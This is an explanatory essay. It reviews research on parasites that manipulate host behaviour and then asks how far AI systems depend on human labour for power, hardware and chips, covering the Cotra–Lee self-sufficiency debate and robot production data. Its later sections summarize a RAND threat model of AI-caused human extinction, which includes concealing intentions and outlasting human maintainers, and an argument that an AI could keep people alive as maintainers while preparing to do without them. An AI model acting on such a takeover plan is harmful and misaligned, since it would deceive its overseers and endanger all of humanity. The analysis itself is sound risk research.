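Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation by Bird Final Hosts*, watched 18 infected and 6 uninfected fish in an aquarium, then dissected them to find out which were infected. Infected fish made an average of 21 conspicuous movements in half an hour, such as surfacing or jerking forward, compared with 5.3 for uninfected fish. The researchers then stocked two pens in a lagoon with identical mixtures of fish, covered one with netting and left the other open to birds for 20 days.

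| | Infected fish | Uninfected fish |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked in each pen | 95 | 53 |
| Left in the netted pen | 91 | 50 |
| Left in the open pen | 44 | 49 |
| Eaten by birds (estimate) | 47 of 91 | 1 of 50 |

Lafferty and Morris calculated that infected fish were 31 times as likely to be eaten as uninfected fish, or 10 times as likely if birds took every fish missing from the open pen. The higher figure depends on a single uninfected fish counted as eaten, and a second would have roughly halved it, but infected fish were clearly eaten more often. Birds also ate 37 of the 46 most heavily infected fish but only 10 of the 45 with lighter infections.

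That last result matters because the infected and uninfected fish came from different places and might have differed in other ways. But it doesn't prove that the flukes caused the odd behavior, because the infected fish also had a second kind of fluke in their livers, and fish that already behaved oddly might have picked up more flukes.

Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors* by raising killifish from eggs and infecting them once or twice a week. Averaged over all their measures, the brain fluke increased conspicuous behaviour 1.8-fold. But the total number of conspicuous movements rose only 1.4-fold, compared with fourfold in 1996, and the margin of error for that total included no effect. A fluke that lives in muscle had effects of similar size,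 so a parasite can change a fish's behaviour without living on its brain.

Weinersmith and colleagues suspect their fish were too calm. They filmed the fish by remote control, whereas Lafferty and Morris sat beside the tank and netted fish one by one. The fluke blunts the brain's serotonin response to stress, so its main effect may appear only when a predator attacks. The fish were also juveniles, small enough for other fish to eat, and the fluke dies if another fish eats its host. The experiment supports the claim that infection causes the behaviour, but it didn't measure predation, so the evidence for the 10- to 31-fold increase still comes from wild-caught fish.

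### Ants that die biting a leaf

*Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a fungus that infects carpenter ants. To release its spores, it has to kill an ant and then grow a stalk out of the back of the ant's head. That would not work in the nest, because ants quickly remove their dead. In one Thai rainforest, infected ants leave their nests, which are some 20 metres up in the canopy, bite into a vein on the underside of a leaf about 25 centimetres above the ground, and die there.

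Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, followed infected ants through their last hours. The ants wandered alone over low plants, and convulsions often made them fall, which kept them out of the canopy. When the researchers placed healthy ants on the ground, the ants took a median of 28 minutes to start climbing a tree again. The researchers timed the final bite of 16 infected ants, and all of them bit around noon.

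The researchers also sectioned the heads of ten ants that were biting leaves. Fungal cells filled the space between the jaw muscle fibres and surrounded the brain, but none were inside the brain. The jaw muscles had wasted, and many fibres had detached from the head, so the jaws stayed locked after death. Hours earlier, infected ants could still groom themselves normally. Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues later mapped the fungus in three dimensions (*Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, 2017). In an interview with NIGMS, a US medical research institute, Hughes described a network of connected fungal cells around muscle fibres in the legs and jaws.

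The fungus secretes chemicals, but it is still unclear how it affects the brain from outside. The review *Mechanisms behind the Madness* lists several other fungi that instead enter the brains of living flies, aphids and grasshoppers.

The position of the bite seems to help the fungus. In *The Life of a Dead Ant*, Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009) moved infected ants from their leaves to the canopy or the forest floor. According to Reed College's *Adaptive Value*, the fungus then grew abnormally and usually stopped. Nobody counted new infections, so the evidence about transmission is indirect, but a fungus without a stalk can't spread. Wasted muscles alone could be a symptom of disease, but the ant's descent and the height and hour of its bite are much harder to explain that way, and healthy ants of this species never bite leaves.

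Sick ants probably don't leave the nest to protect their nestmates, because they die where their own colony forages, and healthy workers that come down to the undergrowth can catch the fungus there.

### Toxoplasma and the smell of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite of many warm-blooded animals, but it reproduces sexually only in cats. Rats normally avoid the smell of cats. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii Infected Rats* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) reports that infected rats approach the smell of cats but respond normally to the smell of other predators and in general tests of fear and anxiety. If so, the effect is too specific to be ordinary sickness.

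A 2020 experiment with mice, *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, did not find this specificity. When bobcat urine was the only odour, infected mice were attracted to it, as in earlier work, but a test with one odour can't distinguish attraction to cats from a general loss of caution. When the researchers added fox and guinea pig odours, infected mice explored the compartments with those odours more than uninfected mice did and showed no special interest in bobcat urine.

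Recklessness could still benefit the parasite. Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, note that it can persist without cats by passing from prey to predator and from mother to young, so it can still spread if a fox eats its host. But one would also expect recklessness from an inflamed brain. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that the loss of fear outlasted extensive clearance of the parasite, so *Toxoplasma* apparently doesn't have to keep acting on a mouse to maintain the change.

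It remains unclear whether cats eat infected rodents more often than uninfected ones. Tong and colleagues call this plausible rather than demonstrated, as does Vyas (2015) in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*. Infected hyena cubs in Kenya approached lions more closely than uninfected cubs did, and lions killed more of them. This is the right kind of evidence because it involves predation by cats in the wild, but the infections were natural, so bolder cubs may simply have been more exposed to the parasite.

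The evidence in humans is even weaker. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* (2011) reports that infected men found cat odour more attractive than uninfected men did, while infected women found it less attractive. A single adaptation would be unlikely to have opposite effects in men and women. Cats also rarely eat people, so an effect on humans would at most be a side effect of one that evolved in other animals.

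### Hosts that guard or feed a parasite

Flukes and *Toxoplasma* gain when a predator kills the host, while other parasites gain from the host's labour. *Ectoparasites enhance survival by suppressing host exploration and limiting dispersal* (2025) describes a wasp larva whose spider host builds a protective web for it shortly before the larva emerges. In the paper's own experiments, parasites on the outside of the body made their hosts explore less, which may keep both host and parasite out of danger.

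A young cuckoo pushes its hosts' eggs out of the nest, and the hosts then feed it for weeks, even once it is larger than they are. Its rapid begging calls resemble those of a whole brood and trigger the hosts' existing response to begging.

In *Zombies without puppeteers*, Starks (2026) asks whether the same is true of parasites inside the body. The insect *Xenos vesparum* infects paper wasps, which then desert their nests and gather in groups where the parasites mate. Starks points out that some uninfected females also leave early and gather before winter. His laboratory implanted a two-millimetre nylon thread in each of 13 workers and only handled another 13. Six of the implanted workers deserted their nests, compared with one of the others.

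These are pilot data. If the thread had no effect, a difference this large would still arise about 7% of the time (ignoring the pairing of nests), and the wound alone might have driven the wasps away. Starks claims only that the behaviour can begin without signals from *Xenos*, not that *Xenos* sends none. His broader point, that a parasite can benefit from a behaviour without having evolved a way to control it, is hard to dispute. The distinction also matters for AI systems that influence people, since they too might exploit responses people already have.

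### Protect first, expose later

If a predator eats a larval parasite's host before the larva is mature enough to infect the predator, the larva dies. Once the larva is ready, being eaten along with its host lets it infect the predator. Parker and colleagues worked out in 2009 that the larva therefore gains by making its host harder to catch while it is immature and easier to catch afterwards.

Suppose a larva takes 14 days to mature. The right predator eats hosts at a rate of 0.03 per day, and everything else kills them at a rate of 0.02 per day. The larva survives to maturity with probability e^(−0.05 × 14), or about 50%. If it does, it has a 0.03/0.05, or 60%, chance of ending up in the right predator. Let "protect" mean halving the right predator's rate and "expose" mean tripling it.

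| What the larva does to its host | Survives to maturity | Then reaches the predator | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| exposes it throughout | 21% | 82% | 18% |
| protects it, then stops | 61% | 60% | 37% |
| protects it, then exposes it | 61% | 82% | 50% |

Exposing the host too early is worse than doing nothing. Exposure can also attract predators that are unsuitable as the parasite's next host. If these predators cause half of the other deaths and exposure also triples the rate at which they kill hosts, the 82% falls to 69%. Protection doesn't have this drawback, because every predator is fatal to an immature larva. Theory therefore predicts that protection evolves more readily.

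In *When to Go*, Hammerschmidt, Koch and colleagues (2009) tested a model of when a parasite should change its host's behaviour, using copepods, tiny crustaceans that carry a larval tapeworm. Infected copepods switched from being harder to catch to being easier to catch at about the time that was best for the parasite in the model.

Across species, however, the evidence supports only half of the prediction. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2026) combined 207 studies of parasitic worms that reach their next host by being eaten. Worms that were ready to infect the next host made their current host more vulnerable by 0.72 standard deviations (range 0.35 to 1.09), so the average infected host was more vulnerable than about three quarters of uninfected ones. Immature worms gave no clear protection, with an estimate of 0.08 (range −0.32 to 0.44,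 where negative values mean protection). When both were in the same host, the effect of the mature worms prevailed.

Protection appears to be real in some species and absent or too small to detect in many others. An earlier analysis of thorny-headed worms alone found that immature worms protect their hosts from predation about as strongly as mature ones expose them to it. Predation is the most important thing to measure, but few studies measure it directly. Hafer‐Hahmann found only eight direct measurements for hosts with immature worms.

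Even the evidence for exposure is probably inflated. Small studies reported larger effects, which suggests that studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and Hafer‐Hahmann's correction for this can only be approximate. The effect for mature worms was also larger in natural infections (0.85) than in experimental ones (0.47). This raises the same concern as the killifish, although adding the difference to the model did not clearly improve its predictions. In theory, manipulation should vary with how much predation a host species faces, but it did not vary with rough measures of that predation.

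### What manipulation does to populations

A parasite can persist only if each infected host leads, on average, to more than one new infection when the parasite is rare. Let birds eat uninfected hosts at a rate p and infected ones at p·x, where x is the strength of manipulation, and let other causes kill hosts at a rate d. A fraction p·x/(p·x + d) of infected hosts then end up in birds. Each of these leads to q·N new infections, because eggs in bird droppings are more likely to reach a host where hosts are numerous. (This skips the snail.) So:

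new infections per infected host = q·N·p·x/(p·x + d)

This exceeds 1 if:

N > (1 + d/(p·x))/q

The host follows the usual equation with r = 0.1 and s = 0.001, so without the parasite there are 100 hosts. Infection raises a host's death rate by p·(x − 1) but doesn't change how it breeds. The table uses p = 0.02, d = 0.18 and q = 0.05.

| Manipulation, x | Hosts the parasite needs | Hosts at equilibrium | Of these, infected | Infected hosts eaten per year |
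|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 78 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 38 | 52 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 31 | 26 | 29 | 3 | 2.1 |

Without manipulation, the parasite needs 200 hosts to persist, so it dies out in a population of 100. With a fivefold effect, it needs only 56. Effects of this size have been observed. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) cite a review of eight studies in which parasites raised predation on their hosts by a factor of 1.62 to 7.5.

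Beyond a factor of about 10, stronger manipulation reduces the number of parasites that reach birds each year, because so few hosts remain. Natural selection would still favor stronger manipulation, because a strain that exposes its hosts more can spread at host densities too low for its rivals. It therefore displaces them even as the total number of parasites reaching birds falls. Similarly, mutualists that overexploit a partner can leave both species worse off.

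If one infected host arrives among 100 at x = 31, the population drops abruptly, to about 15 within ten years, and then partly recovers. The parasite can't drive the hosts extinct in this version of the model because it stops spreading once they are scarce, but a population of 15 could easily die out by chance.

That brake fails if the birds also catch the parasite elsewhere. Suppose visiting birds keep three quarters of the hosts infected, however few hosts there are. At x = 5 the hosts then settle at 40 instead of 78, and when x is above about 7.7 they die out. Lafferty and Morris thought flukes might substantially reduce killifish numbers. They also thought such parasites might even let predators live where they would otherwise starve, by making fish easier to catch. Their 20-day experiment in two pens could not test either idea.

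## What do AI systems still need people for?

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed their machines after reading a treatise against them. Its writer considers the objection that machines can't reproduce because people have to build them. He replies that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The example probably came from Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* says that only bumblebees visit common red clover because other bees can't reach its nectar (text at Darwin Online).

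On this view, machines are obligate partners of people, as fig trees are of their wasps. Unlike Butler's machines, AI software can copy itself within minutes if it has chips to run on, but it still needs people to make, power and maintain those chips.

### Three needs and their deadlines

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in January 2026. An AI population passes if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra counts the chips, power plants, factories and robots as part of the population, so the result depends on what equipment exists as well as on how capable the software is. For example, AI systems might have the skill to run power plants through robots while people still did the work by hand. If everyone then died, the grid could fail before the AI systems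 had built enough robots to keep it running.

The definition combines three needs, which would become urgent at very different times:

| Need | Time before a lapse matters | Work that people do now |
|---|---|---|
| staying powered | hours to weeks | supplying fuel, running power plants, repairing the grid |
| repairing and replacing hardware | years | finding failed parts, fitting new ones, maintaining buildings |
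| making more hardware | no fixed deadline | mining, refining, making chips, building data centres |

AI systems need people most urgently to keep the power on. A data centre's backup generators often have fuel for only a day or two. Without people, the grid would probably last longer near a hydroelectric dam than in a region that relies on fuel deliveries.

AI systems could put off making more hardware the longest. Cotra notes that they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies ran on the same chips. Once they had exhausted those improvements, they could grow further only by mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, printing circuits on the wafers and building more data centres and power plants. To continue indefinitely, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and withstand rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

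*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-diagnosis, a supply of spare parts and protection from weather and animals. Yamakawa drew up the list partly by asking ChatGPT, and three of the 21 concern ethical judgement, which has little to do with keeping a machine running. His ratings of each technology's difficulty also come from language models, so they are weak evidence. But the list includes basic needs, such as a sound roof, that are easy to forget when discussing chips.

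### From the data centre to the mine

American data centres employed 501,000 people in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016, according to the US Census Bureau. California has 17% of these workers and Texas 10%, according to Introl's *340,000 Empty Desks*, a supplier's blog post that draws on the bureau's data. The total includes many people who don't work on servers, and many data centres mainly run websites and business software rather than AI.

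In *Global data center staffing forecast 2021-2025* (2021), Uptime Institute predicted that the need for staff would rise steadily to 2025. Donnellan's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) still lists staff shortages among the industry's constraints, along with limited power and a less reliable grid. Wagner's *Data center labor shortage pushes operators to train, poach and automate* (2026) reports that Digital Realty, a large data-centre company, most needs technicians to keep its buildings running. The company is hiring electricians, cooling technicians and people with no technical background, and training them itself.

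Software already handles part of the response to a breakdown. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster whose large training jobs used about 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures after which the system resumed the job without human help rose from 43% to 98%. Outside technicians still had to repair the broken machines, and their schedules were the main limit on repair times.

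Data centres and the companies that supply their electricity also rely on the same kinds of workers. Deloitte found in American job postings from 2023 to 2025 that both need technicians, power-plant operators and line workers. Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity (Van de Graaf, 2025, *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*), so most of the people who run the grid mainly serve other customers, but a data centre can't operate without them.

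Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the specialized chips used to train the leading AI models. It employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. In 2025, it made 12,682 different products with 305 distinct technologies, and its factories had capacity for more than 17 million wafers. Only some of this work is for AI, so not all 90,000 employees count as AI's workforce. But AI chip production couldn't continue with only the employees who make AI chips, because those chips share equipment, maintenance and supplies with the factories' other products.

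TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it buys their mirrors from Zeiss and their lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. A population of AI systems that took over TSMC's factories intact would still need these companies, or replacements for them, once the machines wore out.

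The supply chain begins with mines and refineries. Van de Graaf cites projections that data centres will use more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year by 2030. That could be about 2% of world demand for each, and the share could exceed 10% for gallium, a metal used in some chips. China controls 80 to 90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths. The quantities may be modest, but the industry that supplies them has sites and workers in many countries.

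### How quickly the hardware would wear out

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Meta attributed 220 of them to faults in the GPUs or their memory. If each of those faults had permanently disabled one GPU, about 9% of the GPUs would fail each year at that rate.

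Without replacements, 91% of the GPUs would be left after one year and 91% of those after two. The share left after t years is 0.91^t, which falls to half after about seven years.

More recent figures suggest that the losses could be faster. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, many of them requiring repair by the vendor. If nobody could make those repairs, the stock would shrink like this:

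| Failure rate | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 91% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years |
| 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.1 years |

None of these is a measured rate of permanent loss. *Leto* (2026) explains that some failures need only a restart, and in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. Counts of interruptions can therefore overstate permanent loss. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78% of them related to hardware. If every hardware interruption had destroyed a server, half the servers would have been gone in about a year, yet the job achieved at least 95% effective training time.

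Assuming a constant failure rate is also rough. Chips tend to fail more often when they are new or very old, and idle chips should last longer than busy ones. Other equipment fails at different rates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites data from Alibaba in which about 0.05% of the switches connecting servers had critical errors or crashed each month. At that rate, it would take more than a century to lose half of them, though real switches would presumably wear out sooner.

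These rates give a value for m, the shortfall in growth that partners have to make up. If the population is the stock of working AI hardware, failures are its deaths and new machines are its births. A loss of 9% a year corresponds to m = 0.094, close to the 0.1 of the obligate species in the earlier examples. The partner floor of 25 in those examples doesn't carry over, because it depended on invented values of B and h. If the population is instead the AI systems that are running, m could be far higher. If half of them lost power every week, m would be about 36 a year. Unlike dead organisms, they could start again if the power returned before the hardware decayed.

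Better software could hide the decline in hardware for a while. If 9% of the hardware were lost each year, the number of running copies would stay constant as long as software efficiency doubled about every seven years. So a steady number of AI systems would not prove that they could maintain their hardware.

The equation also treats every partner as interchangeable, but people who refine copper can't easily replace people who adjust lithography machines. The scarcest service limits AI production, as the scarcer resource limited the simulated plant that traded with a fungus.

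In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages by what would happen to production if all the people or all the AI systems disappeared. At "adequacy", AI systems could produce something without people, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI systems would reduce production more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", production would rise if the people left. She says removing people from any major sector today would cut its output to zero. This is true in the long run, though a solar farm would keep producing power for some time after its operators left.

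AI systems could be adequate at making hardware without being self-sufficient. If robots replaced 3% of the stock each year while 9% failed, the stock would shrink by 6% a year, and half would be gone in about 11 years. In the growth equation, adequacy means that the outside supply, A, is above zero, but self-sufficiency requires A to exceed m.

### How many people would be enough?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about how few people AI systems could eventually need. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, which Lee doesn't dispute. But she thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. These people might not need special skills, because AI systems could watch through cameras worn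 on their heads and direct them through earpieces.

The estimate of tens of millions of people is hard to check. TSMC's staff and all American data-centre workers add up to about 600,000, so the rest must work elsewhere in the supply chain or in services that support it. Data centres use about 1.5% of electricity, but a grid that served only data centres would need more than 1.5% of today's grid staff, since people would still have to watch over each power plant and line. The count could also include the farmers who feed all these workers. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it needs, which would be more informative than either side's intuition.

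Lee accepts that AI systems could one day direct people this way but thinks they would need far more than thousands of people. He points to work in mines, forests and crawl spaces, and on telephone poles. A robot might do 99% of a job, but if the remaining 1% is at a mine in Chile, a person has to be there to do it.

A rough calculation shows that spreading work across many sites can greatly increase the number of people needed. Suppose 20 million people work in the supply chain and machines take over 99% of each job. The remaining work would occupy 200,000 people if they could do it all in one place. If it is instead spread over 500,000 sites that each need one person on hand day and night, it would take about two million people, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes about four people working 40 hours each. Most of them would have little to do.

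Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the scattered tasks too, and a smaller AI population could close most of the sites. Lee has in mind something like a modern civilization, with its great variety of products. They are therefore estimating somewhat different things, although Lee's objection would still apply to any site that even a small AI population would need.

Lee also doubts that numbers are the only problem, because much of what semiconductor workers know isn't written down. If everyone in the industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that sufficiently capable systems could rediscover it by trial and error. If Lee is right, a few thousand unskilled people with earpieces would not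 be enough, because nobody could tell them what to do.

A contributor to an online forum gives the lowest estimate, suggesting that AI systems could start from a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. Another contributor adds that they wouldn't have to make new chips for a long time, because they could take all the world's existing hardware. If they needed only 1% of it, enough would last for about 49 years at a loss of 9% a year, or about seven and a half years at a loss of 5% a month.

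Salvage makes a small start more plausible by postponing the need for chip factories. But the robot factory would need motors, bearings and sensors from other factories, and a few dozen robots would have to multiply a great deal and take on the work of TSMC and its suppliers before the salvaged hardware ran out. The first contributor concedes that today's robots would probably not be good enough.

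### Managing without maintainers

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that engineered pathogens or a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases might be able to kill everyone. An AI would need four things to succeed:

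- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability, in the wording given by The Sociable, to "survive and operate without human maintainers".

An AI trying to cause human extinction would probably leave survivors after its first attack. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, some of them in isolated places, and the AI would have to keep operating after society collapsed to reach them.

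This is less demanding than Cotra's definition. An AI that needed five years to finish would have to keep its power on and perhaps repair its machines, but it might never need to make a chip. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. That would deter an AI only if its goals depended on its continued existence.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could leave people alive to maintain its hardware while it built the means to do without them. On that argument, an AI could begin such a plan while still depending on people, and would need to be able to operate without them only by the end.

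## How soon could machines do that work themselves?

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that an AI population able to maintain and copy itself without human labour might exist within five years, and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee, in his debate with her, put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

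They disagree less about software than these numbers suggest. According to Cotra, Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Lee doubts there would be enough good machines for them to operate.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects progress in AI research to come first. She predicts that within a couple of years AI systems will be able to advance AI research without people, even if only slowly. A couple of years after that, she thinks, losing the AI systems would slow the research more than losing the people would. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. The remaining work would mainly be building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

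Lee bases his forecast on how slowly earlier robots spread. About six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he knows of no breakthrough that they lacked. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, but the company is still years from replacing most taxis. Lee therefore estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, and he thinks nobody has such a prototype yet.

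Both of Lee's examples work on public streets, where mistakes can injure strangers. This would be less of a problem for robots in a mine or a data centre. But Starship also had thin profit margins, and its robots needed human upkeep. Those problems could hold back robots anywhere.

### From demonstrations to work

In August 2026 the Chinese company Unitree unveiled a humanoid robot. Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026) reports that it could run at 12.66 metres per second and jump two metres from a standing start, both of which would beat human records. Lee argues that such feats are easier for robots than they look, unlike picking something up without crushing it, which is harder than it looks. A robot's sprint is therefore weak evidence of whether it could replace a cooling pump.

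Shipments of humanoid robots have grown quickly, though estimates of the total differ. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and IDC nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, as Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

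Much of the gap may come from small robots. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, reported selling 16,123 humanoids in those six months, of which only 921 were full-size, according to HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10* (2026). El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) puts UBTech at 4.4% of Counterpoint's total, or just under 1,000 robots, so Counterpoint probably left out the small ones. Adding them would raise its total to about 37,000.

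El Diario also gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use:

| Use | Share of humanoids |
|---|---|
| entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| research and collecting data | 27% |
| guiding people in public places | 19% |
| manufacturing | 12.8% |
| logistics | 4.9% |

On these figures, factories received about 2,800 of the 22,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 70% of shipments to "industrial and commercial applications". The two sources' figures may be consistent, because all the uses in the table except research and data add up to 70.3%. If so, the 70% includes more performers and guides than factory robots.

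Humanoid robots in factories may only be on trial. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, says carmakers are testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. Many of the 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025 did no productive work. AgiBot, which had built 15,000 robots by June 2026, said more than a thousand were working in industry, retail and services.

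Ordinary industrial robots, such as welding arms, have a much longer record of useful work. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, and IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029, which implies that annual installations will grow by about 7% a year from 2026. Industrial robots are therefore spreading fairly slowly compared with humanoids, whose usefulness is still unproven.

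### Better bodies or better control?

Cotra thinks software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands, which have far fewer touch sensors than human hands and move less precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, described a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot in the same skills. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars supplement cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

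Letting a skilled person control a robot remotely can show whether its body or its software is the problem. If the person can do the job through the robot, its body is good enough and only the software is lacking. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck.

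These examples show that crude mechanical hands can do a surprising amount under good control, which supports Cotra's view. But they don't show that such hands can do everything, or do it quickly enough. People mostly used remote manipulators in places nobody could reach safely or easily, so the manipulators didn't need to be as fast as human hands.

UBTech used both remote control and learned software for industrial tasks in the first half of 2026, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026). That suggests the robots' bodies can already do some factory work that their software can't yet handle reliably. It also means that a robot moving boxes on a factory floor may not have replaced a person, because someone may be controlling it from another room.

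Unitree's share prospectus lists obstacles of both kinds, including adapting to new tasks, endurance, safety and reliable operation in disorderly places, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026). A company has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so the list doesn't measure how well robots perform. Still, a leading manufacturer does not think the problem is only software.

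### Numbers and working life

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if robots as good as human bodies existed and their production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, but said that repair could make the extrapolation inaccurate.

Suppose manufacturers start at 10,000 robots a year. People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000 for 2025, so this is roughly where production stood. If output doubles every year, the total made after n years is:

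10,000·(2ⁿ − 1)

The total passes ten million in the tenth year, or in the eighteenth if output takes two years to double. The table shows what happens if the robots wear out and nobody repairs them.

| Working life | Ten million at work, output doubling yearly | Ten million at work, output doubling every two years | New robots needed per year to keep ten million at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | year 10 | year 18 | none |
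| one year | year 11 | year 21 | 10 million |
| one month | year 15 | year 29 | 120 million |
| one week | year 17 | year 33 | 520 million |

If robots last only one year, the timeline changes little when output doubles yearly, because about half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. If they last only one week, the timeline is seven years longer at the faster growth rate and fifteen years longer at the slower one. Factories would then have to make 520 million robots a year just to replace losses, more than five times the world's current output of motor vehicles, and growth would probably stall long before production reached that level.

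Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Replacing the motor would be far cheaper than replacing the robot, but if only people can do that, ten million robots would need a large human workforce.

How long the robots last also affects whether anyone would buy them. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. If it broke beyond repair after a week, it would have saved only about $5,000.

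Production has already passed the table's starting point. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If output doubled every year from there, the total would pass ten million in 2033, or in 2038 if it doubled every two years, ignoring wear. Market forecasts are close to yearly doubling. IDC expects more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, growth of almost 95% a year, according to Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026), and Bank of America expects 1.2 million.

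Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, so there could be enough robots by the 2030s, at least in number. Lee's median of 50 years must therefore depend on robots remaining clumsy or fragile, or on sales falling sharply once research laboratories and entertainers have bought enough.

### Chip plants and the last tasks

Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work in chip plants. People remain because a machine sometimes needs fixing, perhaps in the middle of the night, by someone who knows that particular machine. Replacing these workers would save their salaries, but he doubts it would make a plant run much faster.

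Cotra and Collier see a stronger incentive. TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects for AI chips, and companies that want to build plants in the United States struggle to find people with the right training. If AI systems had the necessary knowledge, they could staff new plants anywhere. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the main obstacle, for AI systems too, is the workers' unwritten knowledge.

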